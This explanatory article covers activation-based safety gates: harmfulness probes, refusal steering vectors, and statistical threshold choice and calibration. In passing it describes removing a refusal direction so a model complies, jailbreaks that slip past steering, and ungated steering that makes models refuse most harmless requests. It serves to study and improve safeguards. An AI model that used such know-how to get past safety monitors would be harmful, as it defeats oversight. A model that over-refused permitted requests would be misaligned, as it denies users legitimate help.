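# Threshold-gated intervention in model activations: how activation-triggered safety mechanisms trade false refusals against missed harms

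## How a threshold on internal activations triggers a safety response

Threshold-gated intervention is a way to make a large language model refuse harmful requests without retraining it. As the model processes a request, added code uses the model's internal activations to compute a harmfulness score, which should be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. A rule called the gate compares this score with a fixed threshold. If the score exceeds the threshold, the gate fires, and the code pushes the model toward refusal, stops the response, or sends the exchange to a stronger classifier. Otherwise, the code leaves the response unchanged.

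Chat models are already trained to refuse harmful requests, and they refuse many of them. Gates are mostly meant to catch the ones that get past this training, especially jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or wrap a harmful request so that the model complies. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also interferes with more innocent ones, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold avoids both errors in practice, because the scores of harmful and innocent requests overlap.

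### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses open models with 24 to 63 layers and activations of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer adds to a running total for each token (the "residual stream"), and that total can draw on earlier tokens. So the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole request.

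Harmfulness doesn't sit in one entry of this list where a programmer could look it up. It does show up as a direction. Record the activations for a batch of harmful prompts and a batch of harmless ones at the same layer, average each batch, and subtract:

d = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts)

A new prompt with activation h then gets the score s = h · d / |d|, which measures how far h lies along the line from the harmless average toward the harmful one. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built such directions for twelve small models from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.975. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

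A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes z = w · h + b, which is nearly the same arithmetic as the score above, but w is found differently. Subtracting averages uses only the centres of the two batches, while training adjusts w and b to reduce the classifier's errors on labeled examples, so w can depend on whatever separates the batches best. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) applies both methods to the same activations, using subtraction to find a direction and a logistic-regression probe to check how cleanly the batches separate. Probes can also be non-linear. The one in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) transforms the activation before taking the weighted sum, so the boundary between the classes can curve.

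The choice of direction made little difference to AUROC but a larger one to recall at a strict threshold. Llorente-Saguer also trained a direction by optimization, in effect a linear probe without the constant b. It pointed only about 9 degrees away from the direction found by subtraction and had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.975. But a gate runs at one threshold, and when that threshold was set so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, the trained direction caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the subtracted one caught 70.6%.

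### Steering vectors

Reading activations is half of the mechanism. The other half writes to them. During generation, code can replace the activation h at some layer with

h' = h + αv

where v is a steering vector of the same length as h and α is a number that sets the strength of the push. If α is too small nothing changes, and if it is too large the text falls apart. To get a vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues attached typical refusing and complying openings ("Sorry I can't", "Sure! Let me") to 100 ordinary instructions and extracted the main axis along which the two sets of activations differed.

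The idea that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations dates to 2024. Researchers computed this direction by subtracting a chat model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, at the last token of the formatted prompt. Deleting the direction from the activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For a while, many people in the field also treated this direction as the model's representation of harm.

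Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, before the markers that the chat format appends. They then followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the model's activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change its answer from "No" to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to leave the "No" in place.

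A gate can use one vector to detect harm and a different one to steer the model, and sometimes it should. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that their probe's direction detected harm well but did not control refusal when they amplified it, so they used the probe for detection and a difference of averages for steering.

### Why steering needs a gate

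The formula h' = h + αv has no condition, so it shifts every activation, whatever the request. Lee and colleagues added their refusal vector to every input of Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model that refuses few requests by itself. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 98.0%, as intended, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.0% to 91.8%. Six of the seven models they tested this way refused more than 80% of harmless requests.

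Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing on Llama-3.1-8B in *AlphaSteer*. With the refusal vector always on, the model resisted every attempt from seven kinds of jailbreak, but the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell, from 81% to 65%.

In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain geometrically why a uniform push causes false refusals. It shifts a prompt that only faintly resembles a malicious one as far as a plainly malicious one, even though the first didn't need shifting. One remedy is to refine the vector v so that it disturbs harmless prompts less, but the refined vector is still added to every input. A gate leaves v unchanged and restricts when it applies. On Hermes 2 Pro, gating brought refusals of harmless prompts back down to 2.4%, but it also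 lowered refusals of harmful prompts to 83.3%.

Bosco and Srinivasan report a cleaner result on Falcon-Mamba, an open model that uses a recurrent design instead of a transformer. Steering every prompt made the model refuse 86.0% of harmless requests. With gated steering it refused 12.0%, the same rate as the undefended model, and gating stopped exactly as many attacks as steering every prompt. This comparison favors gating because the detector was trained on harmless prompts of the same kind. It did worse on a less familiar set of prompts, discussed below.

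### The loop

In operation a gate goes through four steps.

1. Read the activations at a chosen layer. Some designs take only the last token of the prompt. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, average over all of its tokens.
2. Compute the score s. Bosco and Srinivasan use a single dot product with a probe. Luo and colleagues measure how similar the prompt is to the average harmful prompt and subtract its similarity to the average harmless one.
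3. Compare s with the threshold τ. The rule in *REINS* (2026) is typical: g = 1 if s ≥ τ, and g = 0 otherwise.
4. Intervene if g = 1. If g = 0, leave the model alone.

When the intervention is steering, the whole loop fits in one line:

h' = h + g · α · v

If g is always 1, this is the same as ungated steering. A threshold is specific to its model, layer and score, so it can't be copied from one model to another. Lee and colleagues found that the best setting for Hermes 2 Pro was to steer when a similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048, while the best setting for Zephyr was to steer when the similarity at layer 2 rose above 0.558.

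When a gate fires, it can steer the model, stop it and return a fixed refusal message, or pass the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier that makes the final decision. A fixed refusal is cruder than steering, but its outcome is certain. Passing the exchange to a second classifier is called a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built for its Claude models, with a linear probe as the first stage. The first threshold can be much lower in a cascade than in a gate that refuses directly, because a false alarm there uses some extra computation instead of denying the user an answer.

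Designs also differ in when they read the score. Lee and colleagues check once, while the model processes the prompt, and if the gate fires they add the vector at every later token. Bosco and Srinivasan also decide once per prompt, because the tokens a model generates after a flagged prompt tend to score as harmful too. A gate that checked each token would keep firing and steer the whole output toward refusal. Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores every token because it has to catch harm that appears only partway through an answer. It uses a running average of the scores so that one odd token doesn't trigger it.

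### Gate errors and system errors

A gate can fire on a harmless request, which is a false firing, or fail to fire on a harmful one, which is a missed detection. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that trigger the gate, and recall is the share of harmful requests that do. Each threshold sets both rates, and the pair is called the operating point.

Users never see these errors directly. They see what the whole system does: a false refusal, when it turns down a harmless request, or a missed harm, when it gives a harmful answer. The two pairs are easy to run together, and they can be far apart. For false refusals the link is

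false refusal rate = (share the gate passes but the model refuses anyway) + (false positive rate) × (share of false firings that end in refusal)

with every share taken over harmless requests, except the last, which is over false firings. Bosco and Srinivasan publish enough to fill this in. They used OR-Bench-hard, a difficult set of harmless prompts. The undefended model already refused 32.5% of them, and the detector fired on 21%. When each firing triggered a fixed refusal message, total refusals came to 47.5%, only 15 points more than before. So about 6 of the 21 points must have fallen on prompts that the model was going to refuse regardless, which leaves 26.5% for the first term. Steering in place of the fixed message produced a refusal on 94% of false firings. The sum predicts 26.5 + 0.94 × 21, or about 46.2%, and they measured 46.3%.

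Missing a harmful prompt does no damage if the model's own training produces a refusal. A gate can also fire correctly and still fail to prevent harm because the intervention is too weak. Roleplay jailbreaks, which ask the model to answer in character, succeeded against Falcon-Mamba 81.5% of the time without a defense and 30.0% with the gate. Steering every prompt without a gate also left a 30.0% success rate, so missed detections can't explain the remaining successes. Many of the steered answers opened with a disclaimer and then drifted back into compliance, which lowering the threshold would not have prevented.

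### How researchers measure the errors

Gate errors are cheap to measure. They need labeled prompts and scores, and the model doesn't have to write a word.

Researchers measure false positives on sets of harmless requests that differ greatly in difficulty, so a false positive rate means little unless the set is named. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and researchers often report the share that a model answers. OR-Bench serves the same purpose, but its "hard" subset is more difficult. The detector that fired on 21% of that subset fired on almost none of XSTest's safe prompts. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, stands in for ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of it.

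Experimenters take harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench (520 direct instructions), HarmBench (200 in its standard set), JailbreakBench (100) and Sorry-Bench, which sorts its requests into 45 categories. Models often refuse the plain versions, so experimenters usually wrap them in jailbreaks before testing a defense.

System errors take more work to measure, because someone or something has to read and judge each of the model's answers. The quick method is to search for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but this can count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then helps. Bosco and Srinivasan ran into this problem with RWKV-6, another recurrent model, after suppressing its refusal direction. A phrase search over the first 200 characters classified 28.3% of answers as harmful. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, classified 54.7%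 as harmful based on the full answers.

Most recent studies therefore use a second language model as judge. Dabas and colleagues had GPT-4o label each response as refusal or compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instructs its judge to count an answer as a refusal if it explicitly declines, but not if it supplies the harmful information or meaningfully enables the request. Judges also disagree with one another. Llama Guard classified 98.0% of undefended Falcon-Mamba answers to one jailbreak as harmful, while another safety classifier, ShieldGemma, classified 78.0% of the same answers as harmful. With the gate on, the figures were 5.0% and 2.0%. The size of the improvement depends much less on the judge than the absolute rates do, which is a reason for caution when comparing rates of missed harm from studies that used different judges.

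## What decision theory says about placing the threshold

Choosing a threshold means trading false refusals against missed harms. Statisticians and psychologists worked out the main results on this tradeoff between the 1930s and the 1950s, while studying hypothesis testing and how people detect faint signals. Those results apply to gates almost unchanged.

### Two overlapping curves

Take all the harmless requests that a gate will meet and plot their harmfulness scores as a curve, f₀, whose height at each score shows how common that score is. Do the same for the harmful requests to get a second curve, f₁. The second curve lies further to the right, but the two overlap. A threshold τ is a vertical line through both, and each error rate is an area:

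false positive rate = area under f₀ to the right of τ

miss rate = area under f₁ to the left of τ

Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but increases the miss rate, which lowers recall (1 minus the miss rate). Reducing both errors requires a score that better separates harmful requests from benign ones.

In the simplest model both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter on how people detect faint stimuli, measures scores in standard deviations from the average of the no-signal curve and calls the distance between the two averages d′. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then

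false positive rate = 1 − Φ(τ)

miss rate = Φ(τ − d′)

With the curves three standard deviations apart (d′ = 3), three possible thresholds give these operating points:

| Threshold τ | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

The last threshold is slightly above the average harmful score, which is why the gate misses more than half.

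### The ROC curve

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from very high to very low. It starts at the corner where the gate never fires and ends at the corner where it always does, and every point on it is an operating point. A worthless score gives a straight diagonal. The better the score, the more the curve bulges toward the corner with full recall and no false positives.

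The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each possible score c of a harmful request. The length of a strip is the share of harmless requests that score below c. Adding up the strips averages this share over all harmful requests, and this average is the probability that a harmful request outscores a harmless one.

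For equally wide normal curves, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.983 when d′ is 3. So a gate can have an AUROC of 0.98 yet miss more than half of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This happens because AUROC averages the share of harmful requests caught over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and nine tenths of that range lies above 10%, where hardly anyone would run a gate.

These curves are a reasonable first guess for real probes. Given the AUROCs of Llorente-Saguer's trained and subtracted directions, the normal model predicts 74% and 67% recall at a 1% false positive rate, somewhat below the measured 79.7% and 70.6%.

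Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap between AUROC and recall in a monitor that used activations and text features to recognize high-stakes inputs. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught 64% of high-stakes inputs with a threshold chosen to keep the false positive rate under 5%, and 74% with a limit of 10%. Some of this shortfall came from setting the thresholds cautiously, since the false positive rates in the test were only 0.7% and 2.3%.

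### The best rule for a given false positive rate

A gate could in principle use a more complicated rule than "fire above τ". Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked out which rule is best. Let x be whatever the gate reads, and define the likelihood ratio

L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

which is how many times more common x is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Fix the false positive rate at some level α. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, put in terms of gates, is that no rule with this false positive rate has higher recall than the rule "fire when L(x) > k", where k is the constant that brings the false positive rate to α.

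The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false positive rate. Requests that trigger both rules don't affect the comparison. Of the rest, some trigger only the likelihood-ratio rule and others trigger only the rival. Because the false positive rates are equal, these two groups contain equal shares of the harmless traffic. L is above k throughout the first group and at most k throughout the second, so the first group contains at least as large a share of the harmful traffic. The rival therefore catches no more of the harmful traffic than the likelihood-ratio rule does.

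A single threshold is the best rule for a given score if the likelihood ratio L rises whenever the score s rises. This holds when the two score distributions are normal curves of equal width, where L = exp(d′s − d′²/2), but it can fail when the widths differ. Landy gives an example where the signal curve is three times as wide as the other. The curves cross twice, so the best rule fires both above a high cutoff and below a low one. This could happen with a gate if some jailbreaks scored lower than almost any ordinary request, and a gate with only an upper threshold would let all of those jailbreaks through.

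The lemma also identifies the best rule only for a given x. A probe condenses an activation's thousands of numbers into one score, and no threshold can recover the information lost in that step. The best rule based on the score may therefore be much worse than the best rule based on the whole activation.

### Putting a price on each error

The lemma leaves α open. To choose it, one needs to know how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given its score. Let c_FP be the cost of a false firing and c_FN the cost of a missed detection. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Firing is cheaper when

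p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general threshold rule in which correct decisions can have losses too. The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the losses. If a missed detection is 99 times as bad as a false firing, the gate should fire on any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, including many that are almost certainly harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank is right to decline a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

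Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, which is an easy mistake to make with gates. The right c_FP is the extra cost of firing on a harmless request compared with leaving it alone. If the model would have refused the request anyway, that cost is close to zero.

The p in this rule is seldom the number that a probe produces. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, while real traffic is mostly harmless. Elkan proves a correction for this, which is simplest in terms of odds:

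true odds = probe's odds × (odds of harm in real traffic) / (odds of harm in training data)

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a request a 99% probability of being harmful. If only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the true probability is about 1%. Adjusting the probability for this lower rate assumes that harmful and harmless requests each still look as they did in training.

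Combining the cost rule with the two normal curves gives the threshold directly, in a formula that Landy derives for human observers:

τ = d′/2 + (1/d′) · [ln(harmless requests per harmful request) + ln(c_FP / c_FN)]

For curves three standard deviations apart and one harmful request in 10,000, it gives:

| Cost of a miss, in false firings | Fire when p exceeds | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed |
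|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.12% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Even when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false firing, the policy with the least expected harm lets half of the harmful requests past the gate, because catching more of them would mean interfering with too many harmless ones. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face the same conflict. They have reason to set a low threshold because missing a bomb would be catastrophic, but also reason to set a high one because almost no bags contain bombs.

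### When harm is rare

Suppose a better gate has 90% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which takes a separation of 4.4 standard deviations with equally wide normal curves. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the gate catches 90 of them. It also fires on 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged requests are harmful.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The false positive rate matters far more here than recall. In the gate example, raising recall from 90% to 100%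 lifts the share of correct flags from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% lifts it to 47%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged request. If the gate passes it to a second classifier, the operator runs that classifier on only about 0.11% of traffic, which takes very little compute. The second classifier's task is also easier, because 8% of the requests it receives are harmful instead of 0.01%. If it caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly refused 1% of the rest, the two stages together would stop about 85 harmful requests and refuse about 10 harmless ones per million requests. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since harmless requests that the first stage wrongly flagged are probably harder than average for the second to classify.

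Axelsson concludes from research on operators of power stations and other plants that most people reviewing an alarm's warnings would stop trusting it well before 92% of them were false.

If the gate refuses directly, it refuses about 1,000 innocent requests to stop 90 harmful ones, or about 11 for each. Having the gate is therefore better than having none if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false refusal. Setting the threshold requires a different test, because the 8% of flagged requests that are harmful is an average that includes requests with very high scores. On the normal curves, a request that only just reaches the threshold has about a 0.5% chance of being harmful, so keeping the threshold that low makes sense only if a miss is about 190 times as bad as a false refusal.

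The harm from a false firing depends on the action, so a system with several actions needs several thresholds. A well-known example from medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two cutoffs for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, orders a test between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one. A gate that does nothing, escalates or refuses has the same structure. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for phishing emails by limiting how many legitimate emails each action may affect. At most 10% may trigger any action, at most 1% may go to a specialist or be blocked, and at most 0.5% may be blocked automatically.

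These rates also depend on what counts as one request. A gate that checks a conversation repeatedly has more chances to fire by mistake. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten checks if the errors are independent.

### From gate errors to system errors

The model can refuse a request even when the gate does not intervene, but the cost rule above treats the gate's decision as final. The gate should instead be judged by how much it changes the outcome. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) evaluates monitors for drones and self-driving cars this way, comparing each system with and without its monitor. The hazard that the monitor removes is its "safety gain", the hazard that remains is the "residual hazard", and the performance that the system loses is the "availability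 cost".

For a gate, the availability cost is the increase in false refusals. When the gate stays silent, the model does what it would have done anyway, so those requests cancel out of the comparison:

added false refusals = (false positive rate) × [(share of false firings refused with steering) − (share of the same requests refused without it)]

In Bosco and Srinivasan's test on OR-Bench-hard, the model would have refused about 29% of the prompts on which the gate falsely fired even without steering (the 6 points out of 21 worked out earlier). That is close to its refusal rate on the whole set, so the overlap between the gate's false firings and the model's own refusals was about what chance would predict. If every false firing had been on a prompt the model already refused, the gate would have added no false refusals.

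Missed harm has two parts, with every share taken over harmful requests:

missed harm rate = (miss rate) × (share of missed requests that the model answers harmfully) + recall × (share of detected requests that still get a harmful answer)

Harm can get through because the gate misses a request or because the intervention fails, as with the roleplay jailbreaks that got through even when every prompt was steered. The harm from missed requests depends on how the model behaves on those particular requests, which may be very different from how it behaves on harmful requests in general.

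Suppose that a model answers 10% of harmful requests, that a gate misses 25% of them, and that firing always produces a refusal. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the gate cuts missed harm from 10% to 2.5%. If the gate happens to catch every request that the model would have answered, missed harm falls to zero. But if every request that the model would have answered is also one that the gate misses, missed harm stays at 10% and the gate has achieved nothing, despite a recall of 75%. More generally, with a the share that the model answers, m the share that the gate misses, and ρ the correlation between the two failures,

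missed harm rate = a·m + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · m(1 − m))

A fairly modest correlation of 0.3 gives 6.4% here, more than twice the figure for independent errors.

The gate's errors are likely to correlate somewhat with the model's, because the gate reads the activations of the model it protects. A disguise that keeps the model from treating a request as harmful may also lower the gate's score. When the errors overlap, the gate adds few false refusals, because the model would have refused most of those harmless requests anyway, but it also catches less of the harm that the model misses. Studies of what the score measures provide evidence on whether gates and models fail together.

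Monitors for vision-based aircraft landing show how much overlap can matter. In the first experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), one monitor achieved safety gains similar to those of other monitors at a much lower availability cost. In a later experiment with images corrupted by effects such as fog and noise, its contribution was negligible compared with that of a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. All three monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error at an availability cost of about 0.3, and each added monitor raised it. The conditions changed between the experiments, so overlap may not fully explain the difference.

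### Costs, base rates and real distributions

The formulas need inputs that no theory provides, and the most contentious of these are costs. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator. They compared it to a court's balance between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, which depends on the punishment, the danger to the public and current ethical views. For a gate, costs also vary from one request to the next. Missing a request for help with a weapon is worse than missing a request for an insulting poem, but a single c_FN averages over both. Measurements are also scarce. Gao, for example, did not measure what reviewing or blocking costs in any of the four settings studied.

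The base rate is hard to know because harmful requests are rare and the detector needed to find them makes errors. It can also change when attackers arrive or give up. In the threshold formula, a tenfold error in the base rate has the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. With d′ = 3, either error moves the threshold by about 0.77 standard deviations, which is the distance between neighboring rows of the cost table.

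Many practitioners avoid both problems by picking a tolerable false positive rate and accepting whatever recall comes with it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This Neyman–Pearson approach requires neither costs nor a base rate, but the chosen rate still implies a judgment about them. When the curves are three standard deviations apart and one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% is the right choice only if a miss is about 85 times as bad as a false firing.

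The shapes of the two curves matter most at strict thresholds, where they are hardest to observe. For example, with normal curves, an AUROC of 0.983 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the gate misses 54% of harmful requests if the curves are equally wide. It misses 20% if the harmful curve is twice as wide as the harmless one, and 92% if the harmless curve is twice as wide as the harmful one.

Gao found an extreme case in a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92. If the scores for safe and unsafe cases followed normal distributions of equal width, that would imply about 64% recall at a false positive rate of 5%. At the threshold chosen for that rate, the monitor detected none of 38 unsafe cases. The comparison is loose because the AUROC is for single attempts by the agent, while the threshold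 is for groups of ten. Two other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but raised them in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases.

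## How thresholds are calibrated and what each method guarantees

The formulas above assume that the designer of a gate already knows how harmful and harmless requests score. In practice, the designer has a calibration set of labeled prompts not used to train the probe, and needs a rule for turning the prompts' scores into a threshold. Each of the five common rules implies how bad a miss is relative to a false firing, even if the designer never stated a view. Only conformal risk control and its close relatives guarantee anything about requests outside the calibration set.

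### Maximizing F1

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of firings that are correct. In counts,

F1 = 2 × (harmful requests flagged) / (all requests flagged + all harmful requests)

The designer computes F1 at each candidate threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest value. Lee and colleagues tuned their gates with a grid search of this kind. The method needs both harmful and harmless examples but no explicit costs, because the formula contains them already. Suppose the gate fires on one more request, which has probability p of being harmful. On average this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F1 rises only if p is more than half of the current F1. At the best threshold, p therefore equals F1/2. Setting this equal to the cutoff in the cost rule, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), gives

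c_FN / c_FP = 2/F1 − 1

A gate whose best F1 is 0.93 thus treats a miss as only about 1.1 times as bad as a false firing.

The answer also depends on the mix of examples, because precision does. With normal curves three standard deviations apart, the F1 rule gives:

| Harmful share of calibration set | Best F1 | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Implied cost of a miss, in false firings |
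|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 7.3% | 6.1% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1.7% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.28% | 41% | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | 0.005% | 81% | 8.0 |

Every row uses the same probe. The last column assumes that real traffic has the same mix as the calibration set, which it rarely does. If a designer calibrates on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the gate fires on 7.3% of harmless traffic. That threshold is right only if a miss is about 11,000 times as bad as a false firing. Nobody chose that ratio, which follows from how many harmful prompts happened to be in the calibration set.

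The phishing filters that Bista and colleagues tested show the same effect on real scores. One of them, a small language model called BERT that they trained on labeled emails, had a precision of 99.2% and an F1 of 0.994 on a test set in which about half the emails were phishing or spam. When they reduced that share to 2%, recall and the false positive rate at the same threshold did not change, but precision fell to 70.7%, which puts F1 at about 0.83.

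### Setting a budget for false firings

In the Neyman–Pearson approach, a designer chooses a false positive rate α, then sets the threshold at the score that only a share α of the harmless calibration prompts exceed. This requires no harmful examples, which helps when nobody knows what future attacks will look like. The threshold also doesn't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the calibration set.

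*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this rule to detect images that attackers have altered to mislead a model, a different task from detecting harmful text. The detector counts how many attack-related features an image activates. Its threshold is the 98th percentile of the counts for 100 clean images, for a target false positive rate of 2%. The paper states that this keeps false alarms on clean images to at most 2%, but that is true only of those 100 images. If the threshold is the third-highest count, two of the 100 images exceed it. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of 101 ranks among the counts, and three of those ranks are above the threshold. The false positive rate on new images is therefore about 3% on average, and it has roughly a two in three chance of exceeding 2%.

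*REINS* adds harmful examples to the budget rule. Its gate uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them inactive. The gate scores a prompt by how closely its features align with the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. *REINS* considers only candidate thresholds at which the gate fires on at most 10% of the harmless prompts, and picks the one that catches the largest number of harmful prompts.

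This usually means using the lowest threshold within the budget. There is a choice only when several thresholds catch the same number of harmful prompts, which can happen when the scores of harmful and harmless prompts barely overlap. On new prompts, the gate for a 4-billion-parameter model fired on 99.3% of harmful prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.7% and 4.7%. These are good results, but the harmful prompts came from the same benchmark as those in the calibration set.

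A 10% budget for false firings is also very loose for ordinary traffic. If the score curves for harmless and harmful requests are three standard deviations apart and one request in 10,000 is harmful, using the whole budget makes sense only if a miss is about 19,000 times as bad as a false firing.

### Minimizing a weighted sum of errors

The designer can state the tradeoff openly by choosing a weight w between 0 and 1 and finding the threshold that minimizes

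J(τ) = w × (false positive rate) + (1 − w) × (miss rate)

Gao writes the same objective as a benefit for each detection minus penalties for each false alarm and for running the monitor. The calibration set must contain both kinds of prompts, but their proportions don't matter because J is calculated from rates.

However, the weights apply to rates and not to individual errors, so they have to account for how rare harm is. If π is the share of real traffic that is harmful, the weights match the true costs when

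w / (1 − w) = (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, giving the miss rate and the false positive rate equal weight implies that a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false firing. If a designer thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, the false positive rate should get 99% of the weight.

Such lopsided weights make the chosen threshold unstable. With w at 99% and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, one false firing adds about as much to J as ten missed harmful prompts. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, and one wrong label among them can move it a long way. The minimum of J on the calibration set is also an optimistic estimate of J in use, because the designer chose the threshold that happened to do best on those prompts.

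### Using a boundary built into the score

Some scores have an obvious threshold at zero. A linear probe's output z is zero when the probe's estimated probability of harm is 50%. A score that subtracts a prompt's similarity to the harmless average from its similarity to the harmful average is zero when the two similarities are equal. A designer who uses zero as the threshold needs no calibration set to choose it. *ALTSTEER*, for example, has a threshold at zero.

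Even a threshold of zero implies a tradeoff between false refusals and missed harms. If a probe's probabilities are accurate for a training set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a prompt from that set with a score of z = 0 is equally likely to be either. Weighting the two error rates equally would give the same threshold. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, that threshold implies that a missed harm is 9,999 times as bad as a false refusal. For many scores, zero has no special meaning. All activations at a layer may lie far from the origin in a shared direction, which shifts every prompt's score by a similar amount. Lee and colleagues' best thresholds, for example, differed widely between models.

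Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, describe a system that inspects a model's first response and can replace it with a refusal or ask the model to answer again. They trained their probe with equal total weight on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes 0.5 the natural boundary, but they calibrated two thresholds for each model instead. The system enforces a refusal when the score is at or above the upper threshold, which ranges from 0.63 to 0.70 across models. It tries to reverse a refusal when the score is at or below the lower threshold, which ranges from 0.39 to 0.57. On two of the three models, it therefore treats a prompt that scores 0.55 as harmless, whereas a fixed boundary at 0.5 would have classified it as harmful.

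### Calibrating a probability and choosing a threshold

In machine learning, "calibration" often means adjusting a classifier's scores so that they work as probabilities, rather than choosing a threshold. Of the prompts that a calibrated classifier rates at 70%, about 70% should be harmful. Platt scaling converts scores to probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

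Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression never rank a lower-scoring prompt above a higher-scoring one. The first two leave the ROC curve unchanged, while isotonic regression can only merge neighboring scores into ties. A threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless scores therefore selects essentially the same requests before and after the scores are calibrated. Accurate probabilities matter when the designer compares them with a cutoff based on how bad each type of error is, or corrects them for a different base rate, but they don't determine which cutoff to use.

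Bista and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how suspicious emails were, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. An ordinary threshold chosen on validation data gave 4.0% on the test set, as did thresholds chosen after temperature scaling or isotonic regression. The model used only 11 distinct scores, so all three thresholds had to fall between the same two scores.

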